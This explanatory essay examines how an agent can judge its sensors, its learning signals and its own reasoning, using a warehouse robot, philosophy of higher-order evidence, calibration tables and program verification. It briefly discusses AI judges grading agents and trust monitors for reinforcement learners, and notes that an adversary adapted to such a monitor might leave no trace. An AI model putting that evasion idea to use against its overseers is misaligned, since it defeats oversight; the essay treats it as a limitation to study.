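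The last example is closer to a software agent. Cryptographic programs often need to know whether a large number is prime, and each run of the Rabin-Miller test detects a non-prime at least three times in four. Sixty-four runs should therefore accept a non-prime with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray particle could flip a bit in the computer's memory and make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of that at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month, more than 2⁸⁰ times the test's theoretical error bound. More runs cannot reduce this risk, because they all use the same damaged program. Error-correcting memory removes most of it.

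All these models need a prior probability for the hidden fault, such as 1% or one in a million. Agreement between the sensors cannot provide it, so it has to come from other evidence, such as the service history of similar robots. The models also include only the faults that somebody thought of. If the defective wiring let through a little random noise, so that the two outputs differed on 2% of crates, the outputs would look just like those of two healthy sensors, and the robot would never detect the fault.

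### Agreement when the truth is unavailable

With three sensors, an agent can go surprisingly far without ever learning what was in a crate. Add an ultrasonic scanner, and suppose that the three err independently, that half the crates are incomplete, and that sensor *i* is right with probability *pᵢ* on both kinds of crate. Let *cᵢⱼ* be how often sensors *i* and *j* agree. Then:

$$2c_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1), \quad \text{so} \quad (2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2c_{12} - 1)(2c_{13} - 1)}{2c_{23} - 1}$$

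If the camera agrees with the weight sensor on 86% of crates and with the scanner on 77%, and the weight sensor and scanner agree with each other on 74%, the right-hand side is 0.81. Its square root is either 0.9 or −0.9, so the camera is either 95% or 5% accurate.

More data of this kind could not settle which root is right, because if every sensor were reversed, so that each was wrong as often as it used to be right, every pair would still agree just as often. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, meet the same ambiguity in a more general method, which estimates the share of each kind of case and separate error rates for each. They resolve it by assuming that more than half the sources do better than chance. That is a safe assumption for most sensors, but it is about their reliability, which is what the agent wanted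 to find out.

Outside knowledge can help the robot tell an accurate camera from a reversed one. If the robot knows that only 4% of crates are incomplete, it can quickly spot a reversed camera, because that camera would flag about nine crates in ten. Somebody presumably got the 4% figure by opening crates by hand.

The method's other necessary assumption is that the sources are independent. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) instead models sources in groups, where each group responds to its own hidden cause, only loosely connected with the truth. The paper notes that the outputs do not always determine this model, because a single hidden cause behind every source can play exactly the role that the truth plays in the model with independent sources. If the camera, the weight sensor and the scanner all faithfully tracked the same wrong thing, their outputs would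 also be consistent with their tracking the crates.

Despite these limits, the estimates can be good in practice. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) combined agreement with logical constraints, such as a rule that two labels cannot both apply to one item. Their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies on four real data sets.

Disagreement supports firmer conclusions than agreement does. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, points out that two experts who disagree cannot both be fully correct, while two who always agree might be right about everything or wrong about everything. In one of his examples, a panel of researchers and the language model GPT-4 each judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers. The panel called ten pairs ties and GPT-4 called three. The totals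 for each verdict are enough to show that at least one grader scored below about 46% on at least one of the three possible verdicts, whatever the correct answers were. An alarm built on this reasoning cannot go off falsely, but it misses mistakes that all the graders share.

Developers now face this problem when they use AI models to grade other AI models. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several ways of scoring 2,160 attempts by AI agents at customer-service tasks. An AI judge that graded the same attempts twice gave the same verdict 98% of the time, but it matched the test's built-in scoring on only 49% to 68% of attempts, depending on the task and the agent. The judge's consistency rules out random noise as the cause of the gap, but it doesn't show which scorer is wrong.

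Several judges may also provide fewer independent opinions than their number suggests. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four AI judges tried to find the step at which an agent's work had gone wrong. All four named the same step in 8 of 70 cases. The two judges based on GPT-6 agreed with each other far more often than either did with the two older models, and the paper concludes that the four judges form two lineages with different biases. Agreement within a lineage therefore overstates reliability. Engineers who want independent checks, whether from proof checkers or duplicate control programs, have the same reason to avoid checks derived from a shared source.

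### Track records that confirm themselves

An agent with only one sensor might try to build a track record for it from its own readings. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum retells the best-known example, which the philosopher Jonathan Vogel invented. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge is accurate. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. She also sees that the gauge reads "full", and she infers that it was right this time. She repeats this for weeks, whatever the gauge reads, and collects a long list of successes and no failures. From the list she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

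Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Vogel used it as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On that view, if the gauge is reliable, each of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank is justified, and so apparently is everything she infers from them. Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before the agent has any justification for thinking the source reliable, because such theories make knowledge of reliability too easy to get. The problem goes beyond Alston's point that any test of perception has to use perception, since Roxanne's test relies on the gauge and also uses the gauge's readings as the standard for judging the gauge.

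In Bayesian terms the fault is simple. Let the robot do what Roxanne did with its weight sensor for 1,000 crates. Its log will show 1,000 matches if the sensor works, and 1,000 matches if the sensor is broken, because the robot computes each "match" by comparing a reading with itself. So:

$$\frac{P(\text{1,000 matches} \mid \text{sensor works})}{P(\text{1,000 matches} \mid \text{sensor broken})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

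Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds. The robot began with credence 0.9 that the sensor works, and its credence should still be 0.9. If it has risen, the robot's mistake was to treat "this crate is light" as established when its only reason for believing this was a reading from a sensor that might be broken.

Titelbaum reaches a similar diagnosis without probabilities. He objects to a *no-lose investigation*, in which the agent lacks justification for a claim, knows in advance that the inquiry will not count against it, and knows that the inquiry will justify the claim if it is true. In his example, a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he hasn't. The stories turn out to be true, but it would be absurd for the king to be convinced by them.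 A Bayesian agent cannot run such an inquiry, because its present credence is the average of its possible later credences, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If one outcome would raise its credence, another must be able to lower it.

Jonathan Weisberg locates the fault in a pattern of inference. Roughly, an agent should not use conclusions drawn from its evidence to support something that the evidence alone did not make likely enough. Roxanne's evidence is a list of readings, which gives her no reason to trust the gauge without her conclusions about the tank. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, reply that a blanket ban on this kind of reasoning is unwarranted and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to handle Roxanne's case. Michael Cohen (2025), in *Perfect-Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning*, traces one part of the error to a misuse of the assumption that agents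 remember what they have learned.

A total ban on judging a sensor by its own outputs would sometimes make the robot discard real evidence. For example, the robot could weigh one crate twice. Two readings from a working sensor agree 98% of the time and two random readings agree half the time, so a match nearly doubles the odds that the sensor works rather than gives random readings. Unlike the log of 1,000 matches, this test can fail. It would not detect a sensor that always reads two kilograms too low.

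Titelbaum describes a variant in which Roxanne knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. By her reasoning, one reading proves that it is always right. Bayes' rule gives a more sensible answer. If the tank is as likely to be full as not, a reading of "full" is no evidence either way about the gauge. If she has good reason to think her brother filled the tank this morning, the reading is evidence that the gauge is always right, but only because of what she knows about her brother.

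Some philosophers accept the circular reasoning because they think rejecting it is worse. James Van Cleve argued that any theory strict enough to block bootstrapping leads to scepticism, because an agent that needs a reason to trust a source before using it can never get started. A robot that reasons with probabilities can instead start from a credence such as 0.9 and revise it after later tests. This avoids the circular reasoning and lets the robot get started, but it doesn't explain why 0.9 was a reasonable starting point. Philosophers who think that perceivers are entitled to trust their senses without evidence are in effect offering an explanation.

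### Learning from feedback that may be false

A wrong reading does more damage when an agent learns from it, because what the agent learns affects what it does next and therefore which data it sees. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, studied agents that never find out which of their experiences were misleading. They added a monitoring routine that tracks how far the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) drifts between updates, whether the agent keeps preferring the same action in a given state, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. Every 1,000 steps, the routine sorts recent experiences into a stable and an unstable cluster. Experiences that are more likely to belong to the stable cluster get more weight in later learning.

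The main test used a simulated two-legged runner that learned by trial and error, with rewards for running well. On 30% of steps, chosen at random, a random number replaced the true reward. Over five training runs, agents with the monitor averaged a score of 854 and ordinary agents averaged 805. With so few runs and standard deviations of 103 and 137, this difference could easily be chance. The worst-case score improved more, from 383 to 634. A simpler monitor that tracked only policy drift had a slightly lower average, 837, but a better worst case, 711. The gain was much larger when rewards were corrupted only in certain states, where agents with the monitor averaged 1,914 and ordinary agents averaged 1,054.

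The trust score behaved sensibly. It fell when the corruption began, levelled off instead of collapsing, and recovered once the rewards were correct again. Under large but unbiased noise, it settled at a moderate to high level. In another test, the signs of the rewards were reversed for the first 30% of training, and trust started low and rose later. That result is harder to interpret, because any agent's behaviour is unsettled early in training, even with correct rewards.

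A second experiment trained a small network to classify digits. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps, every 3 was labeled as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. After the labels were corrected, the network reached about 98% accuracy, but its uncertainty, which had dropped quickly while the labels were wrong, stayed low. Zhang and colleagues call this "epistemic lock-in" and interpret it as a sign that performance can recover while the effects of early errors persist. The evidence for this is weak, because a network trained on correct labels also becomes less uncertain as it learns, and low uncertainty is justified when a network is right 98% of the time.

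The monitor measures whether learning is coherent, so it can detect false feedback only if that feedback disturbs coherence. The paper accepts that an adversary who adapted to the monitor might leave no usable trace. Feedback that was false in a perfectly consistent way could also escape detection. If the runner's rewards had stayed reversed to the end, it could have learned to run badly in an orderly way without lowering the trust score.

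## How an agent can doubt its own reasoning

Bayes' rule accounts for the camera's mistakes by including its error rates in the formula, but it doesn't account for mistakes in calculating the result. An agent that suspects its own reasoning has to use that same reasoning to decide how much weight to give the suspicion, and philosophers disagree about whether it can do so consistently.

### The pilot and the overheating processor

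In *Rational Reflection*, the philosopher David Christensen (2010) imagines a pilot flying alone to a wilderness airstrip. She calculates that she has enough fuel to reach another strip 50 miles further on, becomes extremely confident of this, and begins her turn. Then she notices that her altimeter reads 10,825 feet. Above about 10,000 feet, pilots risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs their judgement while they still feel well. Christensen thinks it would be grossly irrational for her to keep relying on the calculation, whether or not she is hypoxic. Even if the altimeter were broken and she were flying much lower, she would still have good evidence that she might be impaired.

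The altimeter reading is *higher-order evidence*, evidence about whether one has reasoned well. Unlike the sight of fuel leaking from the tank, it has no bearing on how much fuel is left. It also matters only to the person whose reasoning it concerns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a colleague on the ground did the same calculation with the same figures, the pilot's altitude would give that colleague no reason to doubt the result.

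Hypoxia could presumably make a pilot too cautious as well as too confident, but Christensen argues that she should lower her confidence rather than raise it because she was already close to certain. The right level of confidence could be far lower than hers but not much higher. When errors are equally likely in both directions, an agent can leave its credence alone. In another of his examples, Ava has credence 0.7 that a Democrat will be the next US president. She doubts that 0.7 is exactly what her evidence supports, but it could as easily be too low as too high, so she can keep it. Brayden, a Republican, also has credence 0.7, but he learns that he almost always overestimates the chance of outcomes he dislikes, so he should lower his.

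The robot can be in the same position as the pilot. Suppose its planning program calculates a probability of 0.99 that the battery will last for a trip to a distant loading dock. A temperature sensor then shows that the processor running the program has been overheating, which can corrupt a calculation without producing an error message. The robot now has a reason to doubt the result, even if the heat did no damage this time and the temperature reading is not evidence about the battery. A computer in the dispatch office that ran the same program on the same figures, with a cool processor, could accept the result.

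### Why a sensor is easier to doubt

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, compares a faulty instrument with an impaired scientist. In the instrument case, a scientist expects a readout on Monday, and one possible result would strongly support her hypothesis. On Sunday, she considers what she should think if she got that result but also learned that a power surge had disrupted the instrument. She should not trust the readout in that case, and she can see this as clearly on Sunday as on Monday.

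Suppose instead the surge never happens, but on Monday someone slips a drug into her coffee that disrupts people's ability to judge explanations. On Sunday she should think the readout would make her hypothesis very likely even if she were drugged, because the drug doesn't affect the instrument. On Monday, once she knows about the readout and the drug, she should not be confident in the hypothesis, because she can't trust her own judgment of what the readout shows. On Sunday she would expect this caution to lead her away from the truth. Christensen allows that a better formal theory of beliefs about the current time might remove the mismatch between her Sunday and Monday judgments, but he thinks the contrast with the faulty instrument would remain.

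The contrast is sharper with deductive reasoning. Someone learns that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then he hears that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, without noticing. His premises still entail his answer, and no further fact can change that. Christensen holds that he must nevertheless "bracket" his reasons, or partly set them aside, even though they are conclusive.

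If he did not set them aside, he could argue that his answer is correct, that drugged people nearly always get it wrong, and that he must therefore be one of the 20% who are immune. Christensen imagines him watching videos of drugged people who insist on absurd answers and defend themselves with the same argument. The argument does not use its conclusion as a premise, but both impaired and unimpaired people can make it. For the same reason, the robot should not take the planner's report of 0.99 as evidence that the heat did no harm.

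Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, attributes the difference to how far people can step back from what they see and what they judge. They can treat what they see as an input and correct it, as they do when they put on tinted glasses or read the warning on a car's side mirror that objects are closer than they appear. A judgement that already takes every known correction into account is harder to correct, because the agent has no further judgement to correct it with. Elga argues that people can sometimes reasonably stand by such a judgement, even if they know that a coin toss decided how they would come to reason. But he agrees that the pilot should lose confidence, because she has evidence that she broke her own standards of reasoning.

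### A credence of 0.99 and a 5% chance of being badly wrong

The natural way to express the robot's doubt is to say that it is highly confident but thinks it might be badly mistaken. The rules of probability leave very little room for this. Let *q* be "the battery will last", and call the robot badly wrong about *q* if its credence in *q* is above 0.99 and *q* is false, or if its credence is below 0.01 and *q* is true. Suppose that its credence in *q* is above 0.99, that it knows exactly what its credences are, and that it gives a probability of 5% to being badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out why these cannot all hold:

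1. The robot is certain that its credence is above 0.99, so it gives probability 0 to "my credence is below 0.01 and *q* is true".
2. It can therefore be badly wrong only if its credence is above 0.99 and *q* is false. Since it is certain about its credence, the probability of this combination is simply *P*(not-*q*).
3. If the probability of being badly wrong is 0.05, then *P*(not-*q*) is 0.05.
4. *P*(*q*) is then 0.95, which contradicts a credence above 0.99.

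Slight uncertainty about its own credences would not help the robot much. If it were 98% sure that its credence in *q* was above 0.99, its probability of being badly wrong would still be below 3%, with at most 2% from having misread its credence and less than 1% from *q* being false.

The robot could restore consistency by lowering its credence to 0.95 or by keeping its credence and dismissing the 5% doubt, and the derivation gives no reason to prefer either. The derivation also implies that the robot should never have been in this state, which is a strange conclusion about an agent that has just noticed its processor overheating.

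The philosopher Roy Sorensen studied an extreme case that he called *anti-expertise*. A person is an anti-expert about a claim if she believes it and it is false, or does not believe it and it is true. A consistent person who knows what she believes can't think this about herself. For example, if she knows that she believes it is raining, and thinks she is an anti-expert about that claim, she has to conclude that it is not raining.

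Egan and Elga (2005), in *I can't believe I'm stupid*, distinguish a faculty that tracks the truth poorly from one that tends to give wrong answers. An agent should hold beliefs from a poor tracker less strongly, depending on how poor it is and how good the competing sources are. They argue that if an agent's own judgement tends to be wrong, its only stable response is to suspend judgement. A robot could correct for a reversed camera by reversing the camera's output. It could not correct its final judgement this way, because the reversed answer would become its judgement and would then be wrong as well.

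In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) replies that real people can sometimes become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts. Other philosophers have held that evidence of one's incompetence could be so overwhelming that one should believe oneself incompetent, even if that makes one's beliefs incoherent.

### The self-respect principle

Self-doubt also seems to conflict with a principle about how an agent should regard its own credences:

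$$P(q \mid P(q) = x) = x$$

An agent's credence in *q* should be *x* on the supposition that its credence in *q* is *x*. Christensen calls this principle *self-respect*. It requires the agent to treat its present credence as the right one, which goes beyond the trivial claim that an agent with credence *x* has credence *x*. Self-respect is a special case of the *reflection* principle that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, under which an agent should treat its future credences in the same way. The broader principle has clear exceptions. Someone who expects to take a drug that will convince him he can fly should not now believe that he will be able to. But several philosophers, including van Fraassen, thought the version about present credences was beyond serious dispute.

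In *Epistemic Self-Respect*, Christensen (2007) shows how the rule follows from perfect self-knowledge. If an agent has credence *x* in *q* and is certain that it does, supposing that fact changes none of its other credences, so *P*(*q* | *P*(*q*) = *x*) = *P*(*q*) = *x*. The pilot seems to break the rule. She thinks that if her credence in having enough fuel is 0.99, it is too high, so her *P*(*q* | *P*(*q*) = 0.99) is below 0.99. This is impossible if she is coherent and knows her own credences. She also can't correct herself by applying Bayes' rule to the fact that her credence is 0.99, because she already knows it.

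There is also a betting argument for the principle. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in *q*, but only 0.1 in *q* on the supposition that its credence in *q* is 0.5. It will accept an even bet of £5 that *q* is true. It will also accept a bet, valid only if its credence is 0.5, that wins £1 if *q* is false and loses £9 if *q* is true. Together the two bets lose £4 whether *q* is true or false. A third bet, on whether the agent's credence is 0.5, lets the bookmaker profit if it is not. Christensen replies that this differs from an ordinary Dutch book, because the same bets could have made money for an agent with a different credence. The bookmaker wins because he knows the agent's actual credence.

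Christensen rejects the principle because of a counterexample. Far more people have a slight tendency to think they are the Messiah than actually are. Suppose reputable psychologists tell him that he, like most people, probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. Supposing they are right about his credence, he should still put the probability of being the Messiah below one in a million. He traces the problem to the assumption that an ideal agent is certain of its own credences. Even an agent with flawless access to its credences would need evidence that its access was flawless, and no evidence could justify certainty about that.

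This agrees with the earlier point that a stray particle could falsify the robot's record of its own credence. But it helps little with the pilot's case. The Messiah example works because the credence is so faint that its holder could be unaware of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the better a coherent agent knows its credences, the more nearly it has to satisfy the principle. An agent that did not know its credences at all could hardly correct them.

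### Revising without admitting a present fault

Egan and Elga solve this problem by placing the error in the past. In an example that Christensen quotes, Professor X examines Professor Z's record and finds that Z's views on geology are highly inaccurate. She then discovers that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga say that she should change her opinions until she is no longer an anti-expert, because her past anti-expertise is evidence that her present views are mistaken. Once she has changed them, she has no inaccurate views to attribute to herself.

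The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves her without a reason to change. If she thinks only that her past self was unreliable, her present views are not in question. If she thinks her present views are unreliable too, she is back in the state that Egan and Elga call irrational. The same gap appears in their example of a teacher with a failing memory who thinks that a student's name is Sarah. If he has allowed for his memory, his credence is 0.90 instead of 0.99, and it falls further when he hears somebody call her Kate. For instance, if he is ten times as likely to hear this when her name is not Sarah, 0.90 falls to 0.47, while 0.99 falls only to 0.91. The larger drop is correct, but it doesn't explain how news about his memory should have lowered his credence from 0.99 to 0.90.

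The objection is less damaging for a machine, because it can store an old conclusion separately from its current credence. The robot can record that a hot processor produced the figure of 0.99 a minute ago, and assess how reliable that figure is before it forms a new credence about the battery. It still needs a rule for turning the old figure into a new credence.

### Deferring to an ideal reasoner

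One candidate rule is to adopt whatever credence a perfectly rational agent would have on the same evidence. If *P*\* stands for the ideal agent's credences, then:

$$P(q \mid P^*(q) = x) = x$$

This rule works well for the pilot. A perfect reasoner in her seat would also have seen the altimeter, and so would be less confident about the fuel. (Christensen argues that even a flawless reasoner has to respond to evidence that it is impaired, because it would not be entitled to certainty that it was flawless.) The rule also makes self-doubt consistent, because the pilot's credence and the ideal one belong to different agents. She can know that her own credence is 0.99 and believe that the ideal one is lower.

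Christensen himself found a problem with this rule. Chloe looks at a clock with no markings and only a minute hand, which jumps from one exact minute to the next. The hand seems to point to about 21 minutes past the hour. She gives credence 0.3 to 21, 0.2 each to 20 and 22, 0.1 each to 19 and 23, and divides the last 0.1 among positions further away. Suppose these are the ideal credences for someone with her eyesight when the hand is at 21, and that she knows this and the ideal credences for every other position. The ideal credence in "21" is 0.3 only if the hand is at 21, and lower otherwise. If she learned that the ideal credence in "21" was 0.3, she could infer that the hand was at 21 and should become certain of it, but under the rule her credence should be 0.3.

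Elga amended the rule to deal with this. The agent should adopt the credence that the ideal reasoner would have after learning that it was the ideal reasoner:

$$P(q \mid P^* \text{ is ideal}) = P^*(q \mid P^* \text{ is ideal})$$

In Chloe's case both sides are now 1. Her overall credence can stay at 0.3, because that is the probability she gives to the hand being at 21. In *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, McCutcheon (2018) thinks the original rule did not need repair. He argues that ideal agents are subject only to random errors, not systematic ones, and that the clock example does not account for this.

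Even the amended rule must treat some claims as certain, such as the claim that an ideal reasoner would update by Bayes' rule. The rule is also of little practical use to the robot, which would have to work out what an ideal planner would conclude about the battery, presumably using the same hot processor.

### Keeping the belief and the doubt

Some philosophers deny that the two levels have to match. They think the pilot could be right to believe that she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence may not support this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes several arguments for this position. Brian Weatherson and Allen Coates hold that a rule of good reasoning still applies to people who have evidence that they broke it, so if the pilot's figures support her conclusion, she should still believe it. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that any fully general rule could tell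 people how to respond well to evidence that they have reasoned badly.

The main objection, from Sophie Horowitz, is that a pilot who believes both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence doesn't support this must think she reached a true belief by luck. If hypoxia kept her from changing her mind, she would have to be glad of the hypoxia. She could also count each such belief as a success and build up a record that made her look reliable, as Roxanne did with her fuel gauge.

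González de Prado, in *Dispossessing Defeat*, tries to keep what is right in both positions. Jane calculates correctly that she owes Olga $55, and then learns that she has taken a pill that usually ruins people's arithmetic. It has not affected her. Her reasons are as strong as ever, but he argues that she no longer *possesses* them, because she is not in a position to rely on them competently. People should respond to the reasons they possess, so she should suspend judgement, and she ignores nothing available to her by doing so.

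The robot may have the correct answer in its memory, but it can't tell a correct answer from a corrupted one. A mismatch between levels would also give it no guidance about whether to set off, because acting on the 0.99 means ignoring the temperature reading, and it can't act on the doubt without putting a number on it.

### Recalibration

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey, gets that number from the agent's record. Her starting point is the *Principal Principle* of David Lewis, which holds that credences should match known objective chances. Someone who knows only that a bent coin has a 70% chance of landing heads should have credence 0.7 in heads. Roush applies this to the objective probability that *q* is true when the agent has a given credence in it. Writing Pr for objective probability, she derives:

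$$P\big(q \mid P(q) = x \text{ and } \Pr(q \mid P(q) = x) = y\big) = y$$

If an agent has credence *x* in a claim *q*, and claims like *q* are true with probability *y* when it has that credence, it should change its credence to *y*. A graph of *y* against *x* is the agent's *calibration curve*. Psychologists have measured these curves in people and found that high confidence tends to be overconfidence. The self-respect principle doesn't rule out changing from *x* to *y*, because it doesn't apply when the agent also has information about its own reliability. The agent can coherently have this doubt as long as it is even slightly unsure of its credence or its calibration curve, but the Principal Principle requires it to resolve the doubt.

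For a software agent, the same idea is easier to apply, because the planner's report and the agent's credence can be separate numbers. Suppose that the robot's log contains these past reports that the battery would last:

| Planner's report | Trips | Trips on which the battery lasted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 930 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 352 | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |

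The planner now reports 0.99, so the robot's credence should be 0.93. The robot treats the planner's output as evidence, just as it treats the camera's output of "incomplete" as evidence about a crate. This violates neither the self-respect principle nor the derivation about being badly wrong, because 0.99 was never the robot's own credence. The robot can consistently think there is a 7% chance that the planner is badly wrong. In the bottom row, the robot corrects upwards because the planner's report of 0.70 is too low.

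The robot can now calculate how much the temperature reading should change its credence. Suppose that the processor was cool for 800 of the 1,000 reports of 0.99, and 776 of those came true, or 97%. It was overheating for the other 200, and 154 of those came true, or 77%. When the robot learns that its processor is overheating, its credence should fall from 0.93 to 0.77. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the sensor is wrong and the processor is cool, its credence should be 0.87. The separate figures for cool and overheating processors fit the robot's situation better than the overall 93%, but they are based on fewer trips. With 200 trips, the 77% could easily be off by five percentage points.

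Rival rules give the agent's own reasoning less weight. Roger White's rule sets an agent's confidence in a conclusion equal to the expected reliability of its guesses, however strong the evidence seemed. Suppose that Anton and Ana reason from the same evidence to opposite conclusions, that Anton is right, and that both learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under White's rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion. Paulina Sliwa and Horowitz think this is unfair to Anton, and propose that both should be 60% confident in the conclusion that the evidence really favours. But Ana can't find out which conclusion that is. Roush's rule uses only what an agent can find out. The planner's reasoning still counts, because its report determines which row of the table applies. However, the correction can't identify which reports of 0.99 are wrong, so the robot ends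 up with the same credence whether the calculation was sound or corrupted.

### A separate monitor, and when to stop

The planner should leave this correction to a *monitor*, a separate program with its own processor, power supply and temperature sensor. Elga assumes, for simplicity, that hypoxia does not impair the pilot's thinking about how to respond to the news that she may be hypoxic, but engineers can't make the same assumption about an overheating processor. The monitor should be simple, since it only has to read the planner's report and the temperature and look up a rate. It should also get the results of past trips from a source other than the planner, such as a dock beacon that registers whether the robot arrived.

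A result by the statistician Philip Dawid, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, gives a mathematical reason for the separation as well. A coherent forecaster that makes its predictions one after another can't consistently revise them in response to evidence of bad calibration from a finite record, however strong that evidence is. If a planner of this kind reported a 0.99 probability of success a thousand times, it would expect about ten failures, and if 70 occurred, it would have to attribute the excess to bad luck. The monitor can conclude that the planner is overconfident, because it represents the planner's reliability as a separate quantity that it can learn about.

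Good calibration is not enough to make a monitor useful. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated but tell people almost nothing. A monitor that replaced each of the planner's reports with the average success rate for all trips would have the same defect. A useful monitor has to adjust each report while keeping the differences between reports.

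The monitor is also a faculty, and it can fail. Its table may be out of date, or it may misread the planner's report. Suppose the robot has credence 0.999 that the monitor is working. If the monitor is broken, the battery might last on every such trip or on none. The robot's credence that the battery will last should therefore be between about 0.929 (0.999 × 0.93) and 0.930. Even if the robot were only 99% sure of the monitor, the range would be 0.921 to 0.931. Further levels of doubt usually matter less and less, as in the reply to Hume's regress.

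The robot should apply the table only once to each report. The table describes the planner's reports, not the monitor's corrected figures, and 93% of the trips with a report of 0.99 succeeded. If the robot also looked up 0.93, using straight lines between the rows for 0.90 and 0.99, it would wrongly reduce the figure to about 0.90, and repeated lookups would eventually lower it to about 0.84. A second correction would need a second record, showing how often trips succeeded when the monitor's output was 0.93.

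Even when such a record exists, consulting it is worthwhile only if the result could change what the robot does. Suppose recharging before the trip takes 3 minutes and a flat battery on the way would cause a 30-minute delay. The robot should set off without recharging if its credence that the battery will last is above 0.9. At 0.93 it should go, and no plausible doubt about the monitor would change that. If its processor is overheating and its credence is 0.77, it should recharge. Heat might affect the monitor too, but even if the robot were only 90% sure that the monitor was working, its credence could not rise above 0.8. If the corrected credence were 0.901, a small doubt about the monitor could change the decision, and it might be worth asking the dispatch office's computer to repeat the calculation.

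## What a proof of correctness establishes, and how specifications go wrong

The robot's engineers verified the same planning program whose battery estimates needed correcting. They proved that its routes never enter a square that the map marks as blocked, but their specification doesn't cover batteries. A program with a valid proof can still be wrong about anything its specification leaves out.

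### From intention to machine

Several steps separate what the engineers wanted from what the robot does, and mistakes can enter at every one. The engineers begin with an intention, such as "get the crates to the dock without hitting anything", and express it as a specification in a formal language. They build a mathematical model of a program that should meet the specification, and programmers write source code to match the model. A compiler translates the source code into machine instructions, which the robot's processor carries out.

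| Step | A possible mistake in the robot | Does a proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to specification | "Blocked" includes shelves but not people | No |
| Specification to model | The planning method cuts a corner through a blocked square | Yes |
| Model to source code | Numbers have no upper limit in the model but overflow in the code | Only if the proof is about the source code itself |
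| Source code to machine instructions | The compiler mistranslates a comparison | Only if engineers also verify the compiler or its output |
| Machine instructions to running machine | An overheating processor corrupts a route | No |

The theorem that the engineers proved is a conditional. Write *A* for their assumptions, *m* for a map, *o* for an order and *S* for the specification:

$$\text{If } A, \text{ then for every } m \text{ and } o,\; S(m, o, \mathrm{plan}(m, o))$$

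The *trusted base* is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be right for the result to hold. It includes the specification, the proof checker, the hardware and any unverified code that the planner depends on. It does not include the map, because an error in the map does not make the theorem false. For example, the theorem can be true even if the robot drives into a pallet that somebody left in aisle 4 this morning and that the map doesn't show.

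### A sorting program that returns nothing

Even a very small program is easy to specify incorrectly. Suppose the robot needs to sort a list of crate weights from lightest to heaviest, and an engineer specifies only that no weight in the output may be greater than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no neighbouring weights that could be in the wrong order. Logicians call the claim that an empty list is in order *vacuously* true, and a proof checker will accept it.

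The engineer can repair the specification by adding requirements, but the obvious ones also allow wrong results. The table shows what a bad program could still return for the weights 3, 1, 3.

| Specification | An output that meets it |
|---|---|
| In order | The empty list |
| In order, and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, as long as the input, and containing the same values | 1, 1, 3 |
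| In order, and containing each value as often as the input does | 1, 3, 3 |

The last specification works. If *x* is the input and *y* is the output, it requires that

$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{count}(v, y) = \mathrm{count}(v, x) \text{ for every value } v$$

Exactly one list meets both conditions, because the smallest value has to come first, as many times as it appears in the input, then the next smallest, and so on.

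This specification completely determines the output but sets no time limit, so a program could meet it by trying every possible order until it found the right one. With 20 weights there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which would take up to 77 years to try at a billion a second. The specification would also be wrong, though still precise and complete, if the engineer wanted the heaviest crates first so that they would go at the bottom of a pallet.

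The planner's specification has the same gap as the first sorting specification. An empty route never enters a blocked square, so a planner that always left the robot at its charging point would meet the specification. The engineers also need to require that the route ends at the dock whenever an unblocked route there exists.

### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists were proving small programs correct long before they had proof checkers. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) credits Alan Turing with a proof in 1948 and John von Neumann with another. C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, later went further and wrote that one could in principle work out all of a program's properties, and all the consequences of running it, from its text by pure deduction. The logician Jon Barwise quotes him in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer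 System Correctness* (1989), a survey of the dispute that followed.

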